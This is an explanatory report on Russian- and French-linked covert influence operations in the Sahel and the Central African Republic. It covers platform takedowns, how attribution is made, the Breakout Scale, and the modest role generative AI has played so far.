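# Foreign influence operations in fragile states, and what generative AI adds

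## What an influence operation is, and why the Sahel and Central Africa draw them

An influence operation is an organised, deceptive effort to shape opinion or events among a chosen audience. The deception is usually about who is speaking. For example, staff in one country run a Facebook page in the name of a newspaper in another, or write as a student or a taxi driver who does not exist. Investigators call an invented identity a persona, and any account, page, group or channel that the operation controls an asset. States run influence operations, and so do political parties and the firms they hire. Platforms have paid attention to these operations in French-speaking Africa since 2019, and in 2020 Facebook removed rival Russian-linked and French-linked networks that were trying to win over the same Central African readers.

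### Neighbouring terms

"Disinformation" describes content and "influence operation" describes conduct, though people often use the first term for both. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia, follows the usual definitions of disinformation as falsehood spread to deceive and misinformation as falsehood spread without that intent. For example, videos with millions of views spread the story that Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, turned down an invitation from Donald Trump to the White House. *The bear and the bot farm*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists the story among several inventions. Whoever made such a video to mislead produced disinformation. A teacher in Accra who believes it and forwards it to her sister spreads misinformation, but she isn't part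 of an influence operation, even if she helps one.

Influence operations can use true stories as well as false ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, defines "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy as sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or look authentic. The rule applies whatever the content. When the operators are in a different country from their audience, Meta calls it foreign interference. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted an "International Burke Institute" through social media accounts, some of them apparently posing as ordinary readers. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site credited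 one, a Migration Policy Institute article on migration, to an Australian professor of food science. A fact-checker might well find no errors in that article's claims.

The European Union uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", or FIMI. Its diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, defines FIMI in EEAS (2026) as a manipulative, intentional and coordinated pattern of behaviour, "mostly non-illegal", that threatens values, procedures and political processes. State and non-state actors can both engage in it, directly or through proxies. The term covers more than Meta's rule because it includes open channels. If CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, airs a slanted report under its own logo, viewers know the source. The broadcast doesn't break Meta's rule and isn't an influence operation in the sense used here, but EU analysts may log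 it as part of a wider manipulative pattern. The report becomes covert if an intermediary site then republishes it and hides its source, as EEAS analysts found with CGTN-linked content in 2025.

Of the roughly 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the EU's 2025 data, 9.5% were official or state-controlled and the rest were covert. But most of the covert channels, 86% of the total, are labelled "state-aligned", which implies a weaker link than state control. That 86% could include both a Malian blogger who sincerely admires Russia and a page run by someone in Saint Petersburg.

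### Rating an operation and reading a takedown

Investigators most often use the Breakout Scale to tell whether an influence operation is a threat or a failure. Ben Nimmo first published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020, and he explains it in an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022). The investigator asks how many communities see the content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers. Newspapers and celebrities also count as platforms.

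| Category | What the investigator observes | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repost only one another |
| Two | Several platforms but no new community, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the content on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to share it in late 2020 |
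| Four | Mainstream media repeat the content uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician passes it on | Jeremy Corbyn's use of leaked trade papers, planted by Secondary Infektion, before a British election |
| Six | A real-world effect, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's summons to the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation known as Indian Chronicles |

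Nimmo claims only that the scale measures potential impact. An operation has to reach people to persuade them, but reaching them doesn't show that it did. A long campaign also has no single score, because its posts can fall into different categories. One Spamouflage video stayed at Category Two, retweeted by a ring of accounts, while another reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers. More recently, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argued that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but misses those that slowly befriend people inside a community, an approach AI makes easier.

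Most public knowledge of these operations comes from takedowns, in which a platform removes a whole network of assets and usually publishes a report. Meta has reported more than 200 since 2017, though that count also includes cyber-espionage and mass-reporting networks. OpenAI's report on the Burke Institute is a representative example, even though OpenAI runs an AI service rather than a social network. It describes who the operators probably were, what they did with and without ChatGPT, and how far they got. Their posts typically drew few views, their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

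Company threat reports share other gaps. Each company sees little beyond its own service. OpenAI could tell that its models had not written the website's articles, but it had to infer from odd phrasing that a Slavic speaker had drafted some of them. Meta warns that its threat reports do not cover everything it removes. Reports seldom include evidence of an operation's effect beyond follower counts. Wanless (2020), in *On Disinformation*, noted that impact is hard to evaluate precisely and that understanding of the field rests largely on social media companies' data.

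Uneven access to data also distorts the record of where influence operations happen. EEAS analysts recorded about 43,000 pieces of content in 2025 and found 88% of them on X, partly because X makes its data easier to get. But they also found that incidents aimed at African countries often run through Facebook groups and pages, and their monitoring does not cover every region or language. The record therefore probably understates Africa's share of the activity.

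### A region of fragile states

A fragile state is one whose institutions cannot reliably provide security, law and services across its territory. Mali clearly fits. JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel (the dry belt south of the Sahara), declared a fuel blockade on the capital, Bamako, in 2025 and destroyed more than 100 tankers in the first months, according to allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026). In April 2026, JNIM and Tuareg separatists attacked several cities together, and the defence minister, Sadio Camara, died in the attacks. In the same offensive, the rebels took the northern town of Kidal and forced Russian troops out, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Russia’s new security order in the Sahel and its Euro-Atlantic implications*.

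Institutions that establish facts are also weak. Schroeder and colleagues describe underfunded and restricted newsrooms, fact-checkers pressured to avoid sensitive political claims, and social media that takes the place of independent journalism for the minority who are online. The risk they describe from AI in such places is a forecast, not a measured harm, but the weaknesses are well documented.

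France, the former colonial power, sent troops to Mali in January 2013 to stop a jihadist advance, then kept a force across the Sahel that never contained the insurgency. Soldiers seized power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in July 2023. The new rulers forced French troops out of Mali in 2022 and out of Burkina Faso and Niger in 2023. Chad, which was not part of this series of coups, ended its defence agreement with France in 2024. The three juntas signed a mutual-defence charter in September 2023 and turned it into a confederation, the Alliance of Sahel States (AES), in mid-2024.

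Russia had come to the region earlier, through the Central African Republic, where in 2018 it sent mercenaries and weapons to protect President Faustin-Archange Touadéra. It later offered the Sahelian juntas a similar bargain. Reynolds, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Russia in Africa*, a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that any Kremlin strategist would have chosen Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger as priorities. All three are landlocked and among the ten lowest countries on the UN's human development index. They gave Russia an opportunity because their rulers were insecure, their Western partner was discredited, and Russia could enter with few resources. More stable states in southern Africa value Russia as a partner but have shown no interest in its mercenaries. On this account, fragility attracts both soldiers and media operations because Russia supplies them as one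 package. The juntas that accept it have their own aims, and they use Russian channels alongside domestic media to shore up their legitimacy.

### From Prigozhin to the Company

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Kremlin catering contracts, put the package together. He financed the Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed online as Americans around the 2016 US election. He also led the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that emerged in eastern Ukraine and moved into Syria in 2015, Sudan in 2017 and then the Central African Republic. Wagner had its own influence arm, which All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of Deception* (2026) identifies as Africa Politology. Wagner's fighters arrived in Mali at the end of 2021.

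Prigozhin mutinied against the Kremlin in June 2023 and died in a plane crash that August. Moscow then divided up what he had built. In late 2025, ECFR identified two successors, one military and one for propaganda.

Wagner's armed successor is Africa Corps, a force of the Russian defence ministry. It landed 100 men in Niger in April 2024. *Doubling Down* (2026), by The Sentry, an investigative group that tracks Wagner's money and arms, dates its first deployment in Mali to the end of 2024, while Amnesty International, in allAfrica's *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026), puts it in January 2025. Wagner announced its departure from Mali in June 2025. Many of its men stayed and joined Africa Corps, but The Sentry found the new force more cautious, with equipment better suited to guarding bases than to desert raids. Africa Corps now has around 2,500 men in the country, according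 to a Reuters dispatch in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Africa Corps Deploys New Drone in Mali as Strikes Increase* (2026). In the Central African Republic, Touadéra resisted the handover because he wanted to keep Wagner, and in late 2025 ECFR could not say how the dispute would end.

The successor on the media side is African Initiative, a Moscow-based news agency founded in 2023. According to ECFR, its head, Artem Kureyev, is a Russian intelligence officer. The agency publishes in French, English, Arabic and African languages such as Hausa and Swahili, and it has recruited or trained hundreds of local journalists, influencers and activists.

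A leak then showed that ECFR's count was one short. In October 2025 *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper, received 1,431 pages of the internal papers of a Russian network that calls itself the Company, and an international group of newsrooms began publishing from them in February 2026. The network was Africa Politology under new management. Forbidden Stories' *Prigozhin’s influence network taken over by the intelligence service* names 60 of its agents and places it under the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. All Eyes on Wagner, a partner in the investigation, says, slightly more loosely, that Africa Politology came to work "in concert with" the SVR. Either way, former Prigozhin staff were still at work two years after his death.

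The Company's priorities match the pattern of state fragility fairly closely. In May 2024 it spent most in the Central African Republic, followed by Mali, South Africa and Niger, according to Forbidden Stories' *Secret documents reveal Russia's foreign influence strategy across three continents*. It also worked to strengthen the AES and hoped to enlarge it, as Forbidden Stories' *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* reports. Part of the Central African money went to a radio station, Lengo Sengo, which has dismissed the journalists' allegations as false. If the documents are right, such payments make the Breakout Scale less reliable. Category Four is based on the assumption that a newsroom picked up the story by itself. A paid station brings the story to new listeners without any breakout, so an investigator who does not know about the payment will score the operation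 too high.

### What a generative model adds

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train a text model on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. To answer a request, the model adds a likely next piece and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Many image models instead start from random noise and refine it into a picture that matches the request. An operator can use one instruction to produce a hundred differently worded comments, or the same comment in several languages, with almost no extra effort. The users whom OpenAI banned also told ChatGPT to hide any sign that a Russian speaker was behind the posts. OpenAI could see this because the model ran on its own servers. The maker of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download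 and run privately, would not have seen these requests. People still supply the accounts, local knowledge and judgement, and Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous networks of AI personas operating at scale.

The Elcano Royal Institute observes that small teams can now produce hundreds of posts a day in several languages, and soon afterwards that people in Sahelian capitals increasingly see well-meant help as foreign interference. Both statements may be true, but connecting them takes four steps: content becomes easier to produce, which leads operators to publish more of it, which means more people see it, which changes some of their minds.

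Any step in this chain can fail. EEAS analysts counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before. The increase supports the step from cheap content to more output, although some of it may come from analysts looking harder for AI. They also judged most of the material poor and its organic engagement low, so in their data the chain largely stops before the audience grows. That finding is itself biased, because clumsy fakes are easier to spot and count than good ones.

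The last link is the hardest to test. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. That comparison is unusually difficult in the Sahel. Malians had their own reasons to turn against France after years of failed counter-insurgency, while Russian-linked pages were urging them to do so.

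Two things limit an influence operation. Detection by platforms, AI companies and outside researchers leads to the removal of its assets, which reduces its audience. Local fact-checkers, editors and regulators act later, on what people believe once a post has reached them. Generative models may weaken detection by removing the clumsy phrasing that has given many operators away, and local checks were already weak in much of the Sahel and Central Africa before the models arrived.

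## The rival French and Russian networks removed in 2020

On 15 December 2020, twelve days before elections in the Central African Republic, Facebook (now Meta) removed two networks of fake accounts that had spent most of the year arguing with each other. One was linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin's businesses and the other to people associated with the French military. ChatGPT was almost two years away, so people had to write or copy the text the networks posted. Facebook shared both networks' assets with outside researchers before removing them, so each network's size and following are public, as is the Russian network's advertising spending. Few cases offer a better baseline for judging what generative models add.

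### The October 2019 takedown

Facebook had removed three Prigozhin-linked networks a year earlier, on 30 October 2019. According to Gleicher's *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, the largest had 35 Facebook accounts, 53 pages, seven groups and five Instagram accounts. It covered Madagascar, the Central African Republic, Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon. About 475,000 accounts followed at least one of its pages, and its operators had spent around $77,000 on Facebook advertisements since April 2018. A second network posted about Sudan and a third about Libya. The operators of all three combined fake accounts with the real accounts of local people, such as Mozambicans in the largest network and Egyptians in the Libyan one.

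Very little of that audience followed the Central African pages. In *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa*, Grossman, Bush and DiResta (2019) found 13 pages aimed at the country, three of which drew more than 93% of all reactions, comments and shares. Kodóro236, a page that posed as a news outlet, published 593 posts in a year and collected about 19,600 interactions, or 33 per post. It had about 1,200 followers, and Agence de Nouvelles Béafrika, another supposed news outlet, had 2,262.

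The content cannot have taken much work, since operators paraphrased short articles from other Central African outlets, seldom named a source, and used the same pictures on several pages. Nearly every page praised President Touadéra, Russia and the Khartoum Agreement, a recent peace deal, and attacked France and the UN. When the French broadcaster RFI reported that the UN was investigating allegations of torture by Russian mercenaries, several pages published long rebuttals. One page, which posted only four times in a year, pretended to support an opposition politician, Anicet-Georges Dologuélé, and criticised Touadéra for trusting Russia. Grossman and colleagues concluded that the operators mainly wanted to rally Central Africans behind Touadéra, whereas the Internet Research Agency had tried to divide Americans.

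### The French response and the Russian rebuild

The French-linked operators were already active by then. *More-Troll Kombat*, a report by the social media analysis firm Graphika and researchers at Stanford, dates their first assets to May 2018, in Mali. The operators turned to the Central African Republic in the first half of 2019, posting about French and EU help, the progress of the national army and, occasionally, Wagner and Russian mining.

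After Facebook's announcement, the French-linked accounts in the Central African Republic turned to the subject of Russian trolls. On 19 November 2019, a YouTube channel called Bangui Square released a video in which a caricature Russian, in fur hat and greatcoat, pays for a news article. The next day, a fake account with a profile photo of Muhammad Ali set up a Facebook group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". The group's first post warned that 2020 would bring a resurgence of false information aimed at Central Africans. From then on, the French-linked accounts wrote about almost nothing except Russian trolls.

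For a few weeks the French operators had a slight advantage in numbers, because Facebook's 2019 takedown had removed most of the Russian assets that dealt with the Central African Republic. Then, between January and March 2020, the Russian operators created more than 40 new accounts and pages. Graphika interprets this as an attempt to rebuild what Facebook had removed, and doubts that it was a reply to the French. If so, the takedown set the Russian operation there back by between two and five months.

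Other fake accounts were active in the same months. *Les réseaux sociaux centrafricains à l'aube des élections* (Jendoubi, 2020), a note for the French defence ministry by a journalist who had lived in Bangui, identifies 40 that had posted identical praise of Touadéra at roughly the same times since December 2019. One of them posted the same item in Facebook groups seven times in under 15 minutes. Jendoubi connects these accounts to Touadéra's party, and cites a local journalist's claim that Russian interests indirectly helped to pay the party's trolls. It is unclear how many of the 40 were among the accounts that Facebook removed, so the Russian-linked network may have been only one part of the covert support for the president.

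### What each side posted

Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) announced the December removals in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia*. The removals included a third network, also linked to Russia, that focused on Libya, Sudan and Syria.

| | French-linked | Russian-linked, mainly Central African Republic | Russian-linked, Libya, Sudan and Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook accounts | 84 | 61 | 197 |
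| Pages | 6 | 29 | 122 |
| Groups | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Instagram accounts | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Accounts following its pages | about 4,700 | about 263,000 | about 5.7 million |
| Members of its groups | about 1,400 | about 29,000 | 64,500 |
| Advertising | none reported | about $38,000 | about $186,000 |

Facebook first counted 63 accounts in the network that dealt with the Central African Republic, the number Graphika's report uses, but lowered the count to 61 in January 2021. The third network was by far the largest, but its reported audience figure is unreliable. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Stoking Conflict by Keystroke* found indications of fake engagement on several pages and estimated that only about 1.6 million people followed the pages that took an active part.

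The French-linked accounts posed as local people and wrote mainly in French and Arabic. They posted mostly about Mali and the Central African Republic, and a little about Niger, Burkina Faso, Algeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Chad. In Mali they praised the Malian army, the UN mission and Operation Barkhane, France's counter-terrorism force in the Sahel, and posted cartoons of jihadists as thieves and fools. In the Central African Republic they portrayed Russians as drunken, violent looters, and published a spoof newspaper in which Russia sends flood victims trampolines to keep their feet dry.

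Graphika found no French-linked post about Central African candidates or electoral politics. That restraint is the main difference between the two sides, but according to Gleicher and Agranovich, some French-linked posts did claim that Russia might interfere in the coming election. Even if the French-linked campaign never told anyone how to vote, it was hardly neutral about Touadéra, because it called Russians parasites and he was standing as Russia's ally.

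The Russian-linked network was openly partisan. More than 80% of its assets with a clear national focus dealt with the Central African Republic. Smaller clusters covered South Africa and an alleged coup plot in Equatorial Guinea, the latter through accounts that claimed to be Cameroonian. The network's Central African pages backed Touadéra's re-election and called François Bozizé, a former president who hoped to stand against him, a monster and a bandit. They accused French soldiers and UN peacekeepers of rape and theft, and one account called for violence against French troops. Another posted a photograph of a letter on UN notepaper alleging that France was using the peacekeeping mission to arm militias in exchange for "money, diamonds, gold or organs". Graphika could not find the image anywhere else and suspects that the operators forged it.

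The Russian operators relied on people from the Central African Republic and South Africa to write posts and run pages, and they asked local journalists for material. Some of these people may not have known whom they were working for. Because of this local help, most posts were in fluent French with the right regional expressions. The South African sites copied news from outlets such as Al Jazeera with light edits. Facebook found no such local staff on the French side.

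Advertising helped the Russian side too. Its operators spent about $38,000 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements, mostly in South African rand and US dollars. A post they paid to promote on Touadéra's page in December 2020, about the anniversary of the republic's proclamation, drew some 3,600 reactions, while the page's unpaid posts typically drew 100 to 300. Several other pages that bought advertisements in October saw 5 to 20 times their usual engagement. Neither Facebook nor Graphika could say what the operators paid in wages.

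AI played a small part in these operations. Two French-linked accounts appear to have used faces from an image-generating model, while other accounts on both sides used stolen photographs. Models at the time could generate a convincing face for a persona, but the operators still had to supply everything the persona said.

### The duel

Graphika divides the clash into four phases. In the first phase, they competed without addressing each other. Both sides looked for Facebook groups where Central Africans discussed politics and posted there, sometimes in the same group. Russian-linked accounts shared articles from their own pages, such as Centrfrik-Infos. French-linked accounts mostly shared memes, links to news sites and one another's posts. In one group that both sides used, "Tout y passe Bangui (RCA)" ("Everything goes in Bangui"), the typical post received one like or none.

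Each side then began to call the other fake, and was usually right. Much of the quarrel was about a 2019 children's cartoon sponsored by Lobaye Invest, a Prigozhin mining company. In it, a lion representing the Central African Republic fights off hyenas with the help of a bear from a far northern country. The English version shows the hyenas under French and American flags, a scene that the French version leaves out. Martin Kossipé, the leading French persona, accused the film of using subliminal techniques on young people. In December 2019, Bangui Square answered with a cartoon about Tatiana, a blonde Russian employee who works on the bear film without knowing where the Central African Republic is.

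Both sides also published fact-checks. In January 2020 Kossipé pointed out that a page for "future African leaders" had a Russian telephone number. In October a Russian persona answered a rumour about a billion dollars in Russian cash by showing that one of the pictures attached to it was stolen. These checks were sound enough, but both sides mixed them with fabrications. French-linked accounts shared a reversed and recoloured photograph of Russian military doctors arriving in Kyrgyzstan to help with Covid-19, and described it as 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. In another image, someone had added the silhouette of an armed white man to a photograph of Congolese gold miners. On the Russian side, one account posed as a repentant former journalist of Corbeau News, a real Central African outlet critical of Russia, and confessed to the outlet's supposed lies.

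In the third phase, the two sides began to share each other's posts, and at least four French-linked accounts became Facebook friends with at least three Russian-linked ones, including one of the harshest critics of the French operation. Graphika suggests several motives, among them camouflage, reconnaissance and a wish to look even-handed, but says it cannot choose between them. Not all the sharing was friendly. The French persona Marius Ndebe shared a Russian-linked post but added that one of the armoured vehicles Russia had donated was already out of order.

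The fourth phase rests on a single post. On 15 May 2020 Eric Humez, a Russian persona whose picture came from a Nigerian user's profile on a Russian social network, wrote that Kossipé had messaged him privately and offered him work with a team of pan-African journalists who fought colonialism. By his account, Kossipé first named several enemies of Africa but eventually named only Russia, and Humez concluded that Kossipé was probably a French agent paid to recruit Central African journalists. He named three accounts as French, two of which were in the network that Facebook later removed.

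If the approach happened, the French operators either mistook a Russian persona for a real journalist or were setting a trap. The story may equally be invented, since its only source is a fake account whose operators had an obvious interest in it. The phases also follow a looser order than their numbering implies, because the Russian-linked post that Ndebe shared dates from October 2020, five months after Humez's accusation.

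### Who was watching

"Anti fake news Centrafrique", the most successful French-linked asset in the Central African Republic, had 34 members. The most popular video on the Bangui Square channel had 151 views, and most had fewer than 100. The French-linked operators tried hard to spread their posts, in some cases putting the same one into local groups as many as 31 times. Individual posts typically drew fewer than 20 likes or shares, largely from accounts that belonged to one of the two operations. One Twitter persona's poll about the image of the Malian army received a single vote. Only one French-linked page, about Mali, had a substantial following, with 4,759 followers.

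The Russian network's page devoted to Touadéra had more than 50,000 followers, but Ben Nimmo, who then led investigations at Graphika, told Stubbs, a Reuters reporter, that neither side had built much of an audience in the country. He said the rivals resembled "two troll teams arm wrestling, with nobody else really paying attention". Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) described the Russian-linked network as early in its audience building and the French-linked one as having nearly no following. Most of the 17 networks that the company removed that month were also either early in their audience building or had nearly no following.

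The presidential fan page had 50,000 followers, but probably far fewer in the Central African Republic itself. According to Jendoubi's note, about 650,000 Central Africans, 14% of the population, used the internet in January 2020, and only about 122,000 used Facebook. The page's following equalled roughly four in ten of those Facebook users. Some followers may have lived abroad, and others may not have been real people, since Graphika warns that operators can inflate such counts. The 100 to 300 reactions on a typical unpaid post, less than 1% of the followers, are a better guide to the page's audience. The network's total of 263,000 followers should be discounted similarly, since more than half of those accounts followed a single page of mostly copied news about southern Africa.

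Central African Facebook users were mostly well-off young people in Bangui or members of the diaspora, but Jendoubi argues that their opinions spread much further than their posts, through newspapers, radio and conversation. In a country where eight adults in ten could not read, most of that spread would not show up in follower counts. The online campaign also had support offline. In late November 2020, posters appeared in Bangui comparing Bozizé to Pinochet, Mussolini and Hitler, and pro-government trolls repeated the attack on Facebook. None of the investigators tried to measure whether any of this changed a vote.

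The result is clearer for the French-linked network. It would probably rate a Category Two on the Breakout Scale, because it posted on several platforms and there is no sign that a new community took up the posts. In the chain from cheaper content to changed opinion, it failed at the step from output to audience. A text generator could have turned 31 copies of one post into 31 different posts, which might have looked less like spam, but it would not have given the operators a page that people wanted to follow. The Russian side had local writers, established pages and an advertising budget. Of these, a language model might have replaced only some of the writers.

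### How far the attribution goes

Facebook attributed the smaller network to "individuals associated with French military". This could mean a unit acting under orders, a contractor, or a few soldiers acting on their own, and Facebook did not publish evidence that would narrow it down. According to the Associated Press' *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*, the company's head of security policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, said that it "did not see evidence that the French military itself directed the activity". Graphika also reported no evidence that French institutions were involved. These findings do not rule out French state involvement, because a social media company can see how accounts behave but would not normally see an order or a contract. The removal was still Facebook's first action against a network tied to individuals associated with a Western government.

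French officials neither admitted nor denied involvement. The military told the Associated Press that it "firmly condemns" such disinformation and was examining the findings, but could not yet confirm any responsibility. It added that many public and civilian parties had a stake in the struggle. The defence ministry separately told the news agency AFP that Facebook's conclusions did not surprise it (The Moscow Times, *Troll Crackdown Exposes France-Russia Rivalry in Africa*). French researchers have been slightly bolder. In *Cyber-influence*, a study from the Paris institute Ifri, De Rochegonde and Tenenbaum (2021) considered the network probably the work of individuals associated with "the French authorities". This is a broader term than Facebook's, though they cited the same investigation.

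The Russian attribution was firmer because Facebook found links to people involved in past activity by the Internet Research Agency and to earlier operations by Prigozhin's companies. Graphika had also identified parts of the network from public clues before it received Facebook's data. Here too, Facebook named Prigozhin's circle and not the Russian government. Prigozhin did not discuss the accounts, but told Reuters that Facebook was a CIA tool that removed pages to suit American interests.

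### Fake accounts against fake accounts

Graphika's report argues that the French-linked operators should not have answered the Russian ones in kind, and Gleicher made the same point to Stubbs: "You can't fight fire with fire." The report gives two main reasons. An operation that uses "good fakes" to expose "bad fakes" is likely to backfire once someone detects it. It also harms public debate, because a fake account that calls other accounts fake gives readers another reason to distrust everyone. Both sides accused people who seem to have been ordinary users of being trolls, and a sham "anti fake news" group casts doubt on the real fact-checkers who might work under a similar name.

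The French government had received much the same advice in 2018, when a report by the foreign ministry's policy planning staff and the defence ministry's research institute recommended that governments limit their own involvement and leave the first response to journalists, platforms and civil society. The report warned that covert attempts at "manipulating the manipulators" could, if exposed, damage the source's credibility and strengthen its opponents.

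Graphika overstates the argument about public debate in this case. If almost nobody saw the French-linked posts, they can't have spread much suspicion. The practical argument is stronger. The operators gained 34 members for their main Central African group, while giving France's critics a documented example of French-linked deception, which an American company published and news agencies reported around the world. This probably harmed France's reputation more than the posts helped it, although nobody has measured either effect.

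A defender of the French-linked operation would probably say that Russian-linked pages were already lying to Central Africans under false names, that the country had few institutions able to expose them, and that readers would have dismissed an open rebuttal from the former colonial power. This is a serious argument for responding through credible local voices, but the French-linked operators only pretended to be local. The official replies of December 2020 did not attempt this defence.

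In October 2021 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, presented a military doctrine for online influence in a speech published by the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. French forces would detect and counter manipulated information wherever they were deployed. As an example of what France had to respond to, Parly described a deliberately false post claiming that mercenaries had killed 200 terrorists in Mali. She also said the armed forces would not run information operations on French territory or destabilise a foreign state, for instance by interfering in its elections. The speech did not mention false identities. A network that posed as Malians and Central Africans, worked only abroad and stayed away from candidates could claim to respect both limits.

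## Who counts as a foreign operator

Facebook could call the two networks of December 2020 foreign because it connected one to people associated with the French military and the other to Prigozhin's circle. On 6 May 2021, it removed another network that had praised Touadéra and Russia and attacked France. This network's operators were in the Central African Republic, like their audience, so it was domestic by Meta's test. But the man at its centre reportedly came from Burkina Faso and grew up in Côte d'Ivoire, and some observers believed that Russia was paying him.

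An influence operation can be called foreign because of who wrote the posts, who paid for them, who benefits, or who was deceived, and these parties are often from different countries. People who call an operation foreign usually mean that a foreign state paid for or directed it, which is the hardest of the four connections to establish.

### One network, several nationalities

Harouna Douamba is a pseudonym. Facebook removed 32 pages, 46 profiles and six Instagram accounts in a network it attributed to one of his three NGOs, Aimons Notre Afrique ("Love Our Africa", or ANA). *One Face, Many Names* (Hundley, DiResta and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly all of the pages had some connection to him. Eleven pages posed as NGOs and 17 as media companies. When one of his groups published a story about Douamba denouncing terrorist plots in Burkina Faso, ANA's page copied it about 15 minutes later,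 and seven other supposed NGOs did the same within the next seven minutes.

Investigators also look for technical links between assets, such as a shared device, phone number or email address. Ten of the 17 media pages gave the same phone numbers. Registration records for five of the network's 18 websites contained the same email address, which belonged to a web developer in Côte d'Ivoire whose own profile was in the network. Records for fifteen of the sites also listed the same organisation, Endurance International Group, but this is weaker evidence because Endurance is a large web-hosting company with many unrelated customers.

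The technical links are good evidence that one group ran the assets, but they don't show who paid the group. Douamba claimed to be an adviser to Touadéra, while a local news agency and an Atlantic Council report claimed that his money was Russian. Hundley and colleagues could not determine who paid the group, but they found signs that Douamba may simply have been selling praise. ANA's website offered African leaders a media group through which to spread their ideas, and it listed prices for online advertising. His websites favoured the governments of Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Equatorial Guinea and Gabon as well as Touadéra's.

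The sponsor's identity also affects the operation's rating. One of the removed pages belonged to a movement that in February 2020 accused four UN peacekeeping officials of trafficking arms to rebels in Bangui. On 17 February the Central African foreign ministry demanded that the four leave the country. That demand looks like a real-world effect, which is Category Six on the Breakout Scale. But if Touadéra's government was behind Douamba, the ministry was acting on its own government's rumour, and the campaign may not have persuaded anyone.

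### Local writers, foreign paymasters

In January 2022 Meta removed a network that is much easier to classify. Meta's *January 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022) describes three Facebook accounts run from Saint Petersburg and linked to people involved in the Internet Research Agency's past activity. The operators contacted journalists in Africa and tried to trick them into publishing articles on their behalf, mainly in Nigeria, Cameroon, Gambia, Zimbabwe and Congo. Had this worked, a reader in Gambia would have seen a Gambian journalist's byline in a local newspaper, and the journalist would have been deceived as much as the reader. Meta thinks repeated removals pushed Russian operators towards using other people's audiences instead of building their own with fake accounts.

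The Company, the Russian network whose papers leaked, does the same thing on a larger scale and often pays. In August 2024 two men who introduced themselves as Belarusian journalists met Olivier Monodji, editor-in-chief of the newspaper *Le Pays*, in N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. They talked about training local reporters and opening a "media house". Chad arrested the two men a month later. In March 2025 it arrested Monodji and three colleagues on charges of helping Russians publish propaganda. Some of the journalists admitted to running "sponsored reports" for 50,000 to 200,000 CFA francs (about €75 to €300), which could equal a month's salary. They convinced the authorities that they had acted in good faith and the charges were dropped, but by then Monodji had spent four months in prison.

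Others knew more about their employers. Russians paid Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist, €45 for each article he wrote for them. He then broke with them and exposed their work in November 2024. His articles and Monodji's would have looked equally local to a reader.

The Company's staff use the term "counter-agents" for the officials, public figures and media people they recruit to gather information, but being named in the files doesn't prove that someone was recruited. The Company's documents list $12,000 towards a conference in Dakar with Elie Kamano, a Guinean reggae singer who wrote an unofficial anthem for the AES, and its agents claimed to have used him to spread stories against Ukraine. Kamano told Forbidden Stories that he was not paid and signed no contract. Both accounts could be true, since the money could have been spent on halls and flights without any of it reaching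 him.

The case of Tournons la Page ("Let's Turn the Page"), a citizens' network that campaigns in 16 African countries for democratic transfers of power, is less clear. Maikoul Zodi, its coordinator in Niger, condemned the July 2023 coup two days after it happened, but barely a week after the coup he joined a stadium rally for the new rulers. In 2024 he spoke in favour of a military partnership with Russia. Some websites that carried his remarks also appear in the Company's payment tables. Forbidden Stories concludes that Russia appears to have infiltrated the organisation, which has suspended its Nigerien branch. Zodi denies any outside influence and says he changed his position because regional sanctions were cutting Nigeriens off from electricity, medicine and food. His reason is believable, and payments to a website do not show that anyone paid the people it quotes.

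The Company, a covert Russian network, hoped African governments would silence an African organisation, Tournons la Page, for being foreign. One of its work plans for the AES listed the group among "pro-Western" NGOs that the authorities should block, notably by adopting a "foreign agents law".

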